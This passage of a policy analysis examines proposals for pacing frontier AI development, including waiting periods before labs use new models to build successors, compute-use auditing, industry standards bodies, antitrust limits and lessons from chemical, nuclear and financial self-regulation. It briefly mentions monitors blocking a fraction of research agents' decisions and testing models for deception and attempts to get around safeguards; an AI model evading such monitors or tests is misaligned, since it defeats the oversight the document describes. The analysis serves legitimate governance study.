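- a waiting period before the company uses a new model to develop its successors

Pachocki had already listed weaknesses of loss, including that it doesn't account for later training and is hard to compare between companies that use different data. He and Kaplan therefore disagree mostly about how much to rely on loss. A mixture of measures is harder to cheat, but it gives a company more ways to argue that it hasn't reached the limit. Someone would have to decide in advance which result counts when the measures give different results.

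### A speed limit on self-improvement

The waiting period is the most developed of these ideas. Amodei describes his version as a speed limit "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and proposes that Congress set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. It would delay internal use of a new model but not its release to customers. It would also slow training indirectly, because researchers would have to build the next model with older tools.

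Anthropic's three unreleased models illustrate roughly how much difference a 90-day wait could make. Suppose the wait had already been in force, each model counted as significantly more capable than the last, and the first finished training in mid-July. Anthropic could not have used the first model for capabilities research until mid-October, when the third was finished or nearly so, and would have developed both later models almost entirely without using the first. Under the 14-day wait that Anthropic is now trying, it could have used the first model for this research from the end of July.

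A waiting period avoids the need to agree on how to convert capability into points, but someone must still decide when a model is different enough to require a new wait. A company that updates its model slightly every week could claim that no single version is a significant advance. The exemption for safety research is another possible loophole.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a way to check whether companies have slowed down. Each company would log what all its chips are doing and publish a summary about every two weeks, which an outside auditor would verify. The logs could also show whether staff had started using a new model too early. The paper's main proposal is to slow companies down by moving chips to other work. In its example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it, while the share serving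 customers rises to 51%. Dean and Larsen think a basic version of the logging system would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, though a company could still hide a small change.

### How much of the research does AI do?

In September, Anthropic published a first set of figures on AI's role in its research, which Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) summarises. Since August, Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken part in more than 90% of it. More than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on its internal platform. Its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work.

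Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company expects these figures would change if the industry coordinated on pacing, so they can serve as a baseline. If Claude leads 40% of the research next summer and safety's share of computing power is still 6%, it will be hard to argue that Anthropic has slowed down in the way it recommends.

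OpenAI's figures cover a longer period. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

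Even if agents instantly finished 46% of an OpenAI researcher's work, the other 54% would take as long as before, so the researcher would work at most about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real gain is probably smaller, because people have to check the results and much research takes longer than four hours. But if researchers now give agents harder tasks than they did in March, the figures understate how much the agents have improved.

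Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported far larger gains, telling METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the staff overestimate the benefit or something else, such as waiting for experiments to run, slows the research. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident.

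OpenAI said in September that it had built the "automated research intern" it had planned, and in November it was still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman had announced that date in October 2025, and the company did not postpone it after endorsing a slower pace. OpenAI expects such a system to help with alignment as well as capabilities, but this is the development that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted to be able to slow down.

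### Spending plans

The companies that build most of the data centres did not cut back either. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they planned to spend up to $740 billion, about 80% more than the $410 billion Tom's Hardware says they spent in 2025.

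Spending is weak evidence about pacing, however. Companies ordered much of this equipment long before September, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. They also need chips to serve customers, so a company following Dean and Larsen's plan could slow its research sharply without cancelling any data centres. The spending does show that investors and suppliers are not preparing for a long halt. It also makes a halt more expensive, because a company must pay for its chips whether or not it trains new models on them.

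### Slower than it would have been?

None of this proves that the companies broke their word. By Altman's definition, a company is pacing itself if it would have gone faster without its safety work. Suppose AI's help would have made a company's progress 2.2 times as fast as last year's, but safety work reduced that to 2.0. The company would have slowed itself down, even though outsiders would see its pace double.

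The index could not detect the delays that companies have announced. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, and at twice that rate it is 3.2. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have set it back by less than one point even at the faster rate. These amounts are too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the scores. Anthropic's postponed training run also can't have affected any score from 2026, because the model it will produce does not exist yet.

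Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. A company could give an evaluator its training schedule months in advance, so that it could not later claim a delay that never happened. If it withheld a model, the evaluator could confirm that the model was finished, that it was better than the models on sale, and that staff were not using it to build the next one. Customers could not see what OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra while it was withheld, which is why the last check matters.

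Another approach is to compare companies that say they are pacing with those that don't, but the followers learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind the American frontier but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not build on American advances. If the leaders slowed down, their followers would probably slow down too, so the comparison would understate the slowdown.

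The delays known so far total weeks of training at OpenAI and at least six weeks at Anthropic. They may well have been real sacrifices in a close race. But by METR's central estimate, acceleration had gained Anthropic about a year of progress in the twelve months to October, many times more than it has given up through the delays.

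## Can the AI industry regulate itself?

AI companies can agree on common tests and standards without waiting for a law. They would find it much harder to hold one another to a slower pace of development, because each could gain by cheating and nobody has the power to punish it. In other industries, self-regulation has worked best when a government agency was ready to step in.

### Why racing pays

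Suppose two equally advanced companies each choose between pacing and racing. The table shows what one of them gains, counting both profit and safety.

| | Its rival paces | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

If its rival paces, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the industry in July. A mutual promise to pace doesn't by itself change these payoffs, so each company would still do better by racing.

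An agreement that penalises racing can change these payoffs. Let *p* be the chance that an inspector catches a company racing, and *F* the penalty, measured in the same units as the payoffs. On average, racing then brings 4 − *pF* against a rival that paces and 1 − *pF* against one that races. Pacing is better in both cases if *pF* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty must be greater than 4, which is more than a company could gain by racing alone. If they catch four in five, any penalty above 1.25 is enough. Good inspection therefore allows milder penalties, but the agreement needs both inspection and penalties to work.

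At the end of 2026 the industry has some inspection but no penalty for moving too fast. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators, who see only part of what goes on, and the other frontier companies have not. No company has agreed to a maximum pace, so even a perfect inspector would have no violation to report. The laws in force punish other failures, such as not publishing a safety framework, and their fines would be too small to deter cheating in any case. If 1 in the table stands for $1 billion, a state fine of $1 million is 0.001. The largest European fine for a company with OpenAI's revenue would be about $800 million, or 0.8, which would not deter cheating even if regulators caught every case. An order to take a model off the European market could cost a company more than that, but regulators can't issue one for speed alone.

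Even without a regulator, companies might also punish each other for racing, because they face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each company paces until it sees the other race, and then races forever. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If *d* is the value a company puts on the next round relative to the present one, pacing is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 1/3. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, *d* must be at least about 0.58. Most companies probably care that much about their future. But a company that expects the first developer of self-improving AI to win permanently will treat the present round as the last one, so the threat of retaliation won't deter it.

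### Where the model is too simple

An agreement among five companies is more fragile than one between two. If each company has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 59%, and a single holdout can take customers from the rest. Still, five is a small number compared with most industries, which makes it much easier for the companies to monitor each other.

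American companies could not apply any penalty they agreed on to Chinese developers, so *F* is zero for those developers. An American slowdown would slow them somewhat, because they learn from American models. But the closer they get to the frontier, the more an American company that slows down risks losing to a Chinese rival that inspectors cannot visit.

The table also leaves out rewards for being careful. If a company that paces gains a benefit *b* from customers or recruits, pacing is the better choice when *pF* + *b* is greater than 1. If *b* is 0.6, the expected penalty *pF* needs to exceed only 0.4.

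Some leaders may also fear a catastrophe so much that racing alone is worth less to them than pacing together. If the 4 in the table were a 2, a company would prefer to pace whenever it trusted its rival to do the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that Anthropic described itself in roughly these terms in June, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such a company needs proof that its rivals are pacing more than it needs a threat. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

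### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, then still chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI. An industry pays for such a body, which sets and enforces rules for its members, often under government supervision. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the eye of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the AI body would work in stages:

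1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and keeps them up to date. Any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. Weaker models from start-ups and universities are exempt.
2. Companies voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Together with federal agencies and national laboratories, the body tests them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
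3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can offer it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

The industry would provide most of the body's money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would help write the first tests, but the body would later develop secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

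The plan defines the frontier by what models can do, which avoids the main weakness of laws based on the number of training operations: efficient new models can fall below their thresholds. But the plan mostly governs releases, and a company could use a dangerous model to build its successor long before submitting it for review. Only the fourth stage deals with the pace of development, which Hassabis covers in a single clause.

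According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year and called what he had heard from the administration "very positive". The White House accord that followed in September committed companies to regular meetings about standards but did not create such a body.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) names business leaders who supported the idea, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Altman called it thoughtful. The leading AI companies still preferred different kinds of regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Amodei's preferred model to the Federal Aviation Administration, in that a government agency could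 block a release from the first day. Altman's model, an American-led forum of countries, was closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In August Amodei said he also supported Hassabis's ideas for a body like FINRA, so the proposals don't exclude one another.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three policy researchers, two of them former AI officials at US government agencies, think the details will decide whether the body works. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), they warn that without guaranteed access it could evaluate only what companies chose to show it. It would also become a prime target for spies, because it would hold unreleased models from every leading company. They would divide the work so that funders outside the industry pay for writing the standards, AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public carry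 out the evaluations. Companies would have to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

#### The talks and the state lawmakers' appeal

On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic, Google and others since Hassabis published his proposal, Hindustan Times reports. The companies had not agreed on how to proceed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company would develop voluntary standards "with or without government support", but that these would complement, not replace, mandatory federal safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded binding international rules instead, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

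Five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws had already made a more ambitious request. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier companies to "immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify that they kept to it. As legislators, the sponsors had more reason than most to prefer a law, and they insisted that the framework should not replace one. They asked for it because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

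Their framework would go further than Hassabis's first three stages because it covers pace as well as testing. But the statement includes no penalty. In the two-company model, a company that cheated would be more likely to be caught, but it would still face only bad publicity.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law, but Lehane said they didn't need one, Business Today reports. Both may be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

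Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition. But they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, so it carries much more legal risk than an agreement on common testing methods.

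Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, its developer pauses work on it, and other companies stop developing similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The companies could arrange this in three ways:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This is fairly safe legally, because there is no agreement, but a company that pauses alone achieves little.
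- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products.
- The companies commit to one another. This is the riskiest, because a court could condemn it automatically.

A pause works better if companies commit to it, notify one another, allow inspection and punish cheating. A plaintiff would use evidence of these same measures to prove an illegal agreement, so whatever raises *pF* also tends to raise the legal risk.

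Acting for the sake of safety may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company found liable could owe three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to, so encouragement from the White House or from five state legislators would offer little protection.

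Companies don't have much official guidance either. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Trump administration asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, but had not issued any by the time aicentral reviewed the matter in *The "Safety" Cartel*. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, wants the new guidelines to give companies more certainty about coordinating safety tests.

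Congress could solve the problem more cleanly by requiring companies to stop at a certain threshold, because obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. A standards body supervised by the government might also be immune from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. But those commissions were plain price-fixing, and the SEC abolished them that same year. Government supervision can protect a cartel as well as a safety rule, so whoever supervises an AI standards body would have to be willing to overrule it.

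### What happened in other industries

#### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

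King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how the programme contained more than 100 management practices but let companies set their own targets and assess their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but never did. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used official records of toxic emissions and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

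Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies, and in the main comparison they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own past record, membership made no significant difference, though few companies had joined or left during the period. The programme may not have made members worse, but there was no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have reported a large improvement that it would have made without the programme.

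*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, dealt better with the problem that companies choose whether to join. It used reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant being measured. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, but it should not directly change emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, the study found no reduction in pollution from membership on average. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised plants' toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, by 7–9%. That is about a year of progress for the average plant, which was cutting this kind of pollution by 6% a year.

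King and Lenox suggest that a programme like Responsible Care can act as a "smoke screen", with poor performers joining to look like everyone else and some members making less effort once they have joined. These studies cover the years before Responsible Care added independent certification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing. AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care, since each company chooses its own thresholds.

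#### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit plants and grade them, and chief executives see one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, discussing his work, point to the threat of intervention by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the "gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the commission its own assessment of a plant, and once the commission ordered a shutdown. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO was not the only reason plants became safer.

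Nuclear operators also had less reason to cheat than AI companies do. Many had regional monopolies, so a company that cut corners on safety could not take its neighbour's customers. In the model, racing alone would have raised an operator's payoff by less than 1, so a small expected penalty was enough to outweigh the gain. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would need a stronger deterrent.

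#### Finance

Most American brokerages must belong to FINRA, whose board must have more public members than industry members. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a brokerage, and expulsion usually ends its business. An AI company, by contrast, could leave a voluntary standards body and keep selling its models.

Even these powers have sometimes failed. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares avoided prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. In 1996 the SEC found that the dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police them, and the association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. Outsiders had discovered the problem using public prices. There is no such public record of the pace of AI research, which makes inspectors inside the companies more important.

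| Programme | Who checks members | What a poor performer risks | Government's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Each company checks itself | Embarrassment | Separate pollution laws | No measurable benefit |
| INPO | The institute's inspectors | A bad grade, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | The regulator can shut a plant | Probably much safer plants |
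| FINRA and its predecessor | The body's examiners | Fines or expulsion from the business | The SEC supervises the body | Mixed; the SEC had to intervene |
| White House accord | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | Criticism | No agency enforces it | Too early to tell |

Whether self-regulation works seems to depend less on who writes the rules than on who checks that companies follow them and what happens when they don't. King and Lenox suspect that it needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be honest and close enough to know what a company is doing. METR's team at Anthropic comes fairly close to that description, but its only sanction is publicity.

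### Would pacing create a cartel?

Aidan Gomez of Cohere argues that the largest American companies are using fear to win control over the rules and the speed of progress. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC gave special status to three credit-rating firms without publishing how others could earn it. These firms were paid by the companies whose securities they graded, and before the financial crisis they gave top grades to securities built on risky mortgages. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

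The American Conservative adds that AI companies have a financial motive for slowing down. They spend enormous sums because each fears that the others will overtake it. If they all slow down, each can spend less without falling behind. The table at the start of this section fits that accusation as well as it fits a sincere safety agreement, since two companies that pace gain 3 each whether the benefit is avoiding a disaster or spending less.

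The best reply is that pacing could expose its members to more competition, whereas a cartel normally protects them from it. Amodei says Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the best models and leave everyone else free to catch up. If the leaders paused for six months, a company six months behind could match them, and customers would have another supplier.

But whether this reply holds depends on the agreement's terms. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a rival's model passes it. Outsiders should therefore set the thresholds. The companies should publish what they agree, and the agreement should have nothing to do with prices or customers. An end date would also force the companies to justify renewing the agreement.

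Gomez has an interest in this argument too, because Cohere would gain if its larger rivals slowed down but would lose if they wrote costly rules for everyone. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants solutions to come from governments and the public, in consultation with industry. He also praised Trump's opposition to self-regulation, although Trump was resisting new government guardrails as well. Rejecting self-regulation without some government action leaves the companies to race each other.

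### Would regulation protect the leaders?

David Sacks's charge is regulatory capture. He says Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow. An article in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no maker of cheap generic drugs could get through it. Sacks calls Amodei's proposal "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicts that models would wait in line for testing while China's developers carried on, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

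The worry about cost is sound. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August, but 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. Amodei answers that Anthropic supports rules that exempt small companies, as California's law largely does, and that it has asked the government to test the leading models more rigorously than others. Such exemptions address much of the objection for start-ups, but they help less when a company grows too large to qualify or a well-funded newcomer tries to build a frontier model.

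Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must obey food safety rules, and that large chains find those rules easier to follow. China also has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But a restaurant doesn't need a new inspection for every dish, whereas an AI company might wait up to 30 days for each major model. The testing body's budget matters as much as its powers, because the queue Sacks describes could form if it had too few staff.

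Regulatory capture can also make a regulator too gentle with the companies it supervises. Self-regulation is especially vulnerable to this because the industry pays the regulator's staff and knows the most about what is being regulated. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that giving public members a majority on the board is enough protection, since those members can develop conflicts of interest too. An outside agency that can overrule the board, as the SEC did with the stock dealers, is a better safeguard.

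### Who could hold a company to account?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions to judge accountability. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to make the company justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. US regulation of medical devices meets all three, because the regulator reviews evidence before approval, holds public discussions and can order recalls.

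Voluntary AI commitments meet the first condition in part, at the companies that admit evaluators. A congressional committee can question an executive, but no expert body is permanently responsible for demanding explanations, and none can punish a company for going too fast. Rost considers these commitments the weakest in design of the six arrangements he compares. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the power to impose consequences could hardly be rated highly when it doesn't exist.

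Defenders of voluntary standards can argue that companies can adopt them quickly. Illinois's first compulsory audits are due in 2028, while companies could agree on a test next month. A voluntary trial period would also show which tests work before a law makes them permanent. This matters because the science of evaluating AI models is immature, as Nguyen and colleagues stress.

This is a good reason to start with voluntary rules, but not to keep them voluntary indefinitely. Hassabis would make his review compulsory once it proved reliable, but he gives no date and doesn't say who would decide. The companies could delay that decision for years by finding faults in the tests. A law could set the date in advance and let an agency postpone it only if the agency published its reasons.

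### A race to the top

Amodei has a more hopeful account of how companies can restrain one another. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a careful practice is possible and the market pushes others to copy it. In November he said that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

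The model represents this as the extra benefit *b*, and some evidence supports it. Other companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, though the Seoul commitments also pushed them to, and Altman promised embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei doing so. But OpenAI then gave its evaluators narrower terms, so a company can copy an announcement more fully than the practice. Companies can also follow each other in backing away from commitments, as they did with their promises to stop.

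Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. They can see whether a company publishes a framework, but not whether it waits two weeks before using a new model in its research. Customers may not care enough in any case. Kahn attributes Anthropic's rapid growth partly to demand for its coding tools, and a company that slowed development too much might have worse tools to sell. The race to the top is therefore likely to spread visible practices that are fairly easy to adopt, and much less likely to slow model development.

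Amodei also admits that leading the field gives a company more influence on the others but speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't test whether the industry would have been slower or more careless without Anthropic.

He also concedes that self-regulation is not a complete solution. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and Amodei had written in September that some of the coordination he wanted "will require government support". Good examples and market pressure may be enough to influence a company that wants to look careful, but one well-funded rival that doesn't care can still make pacing too expensive for the others.
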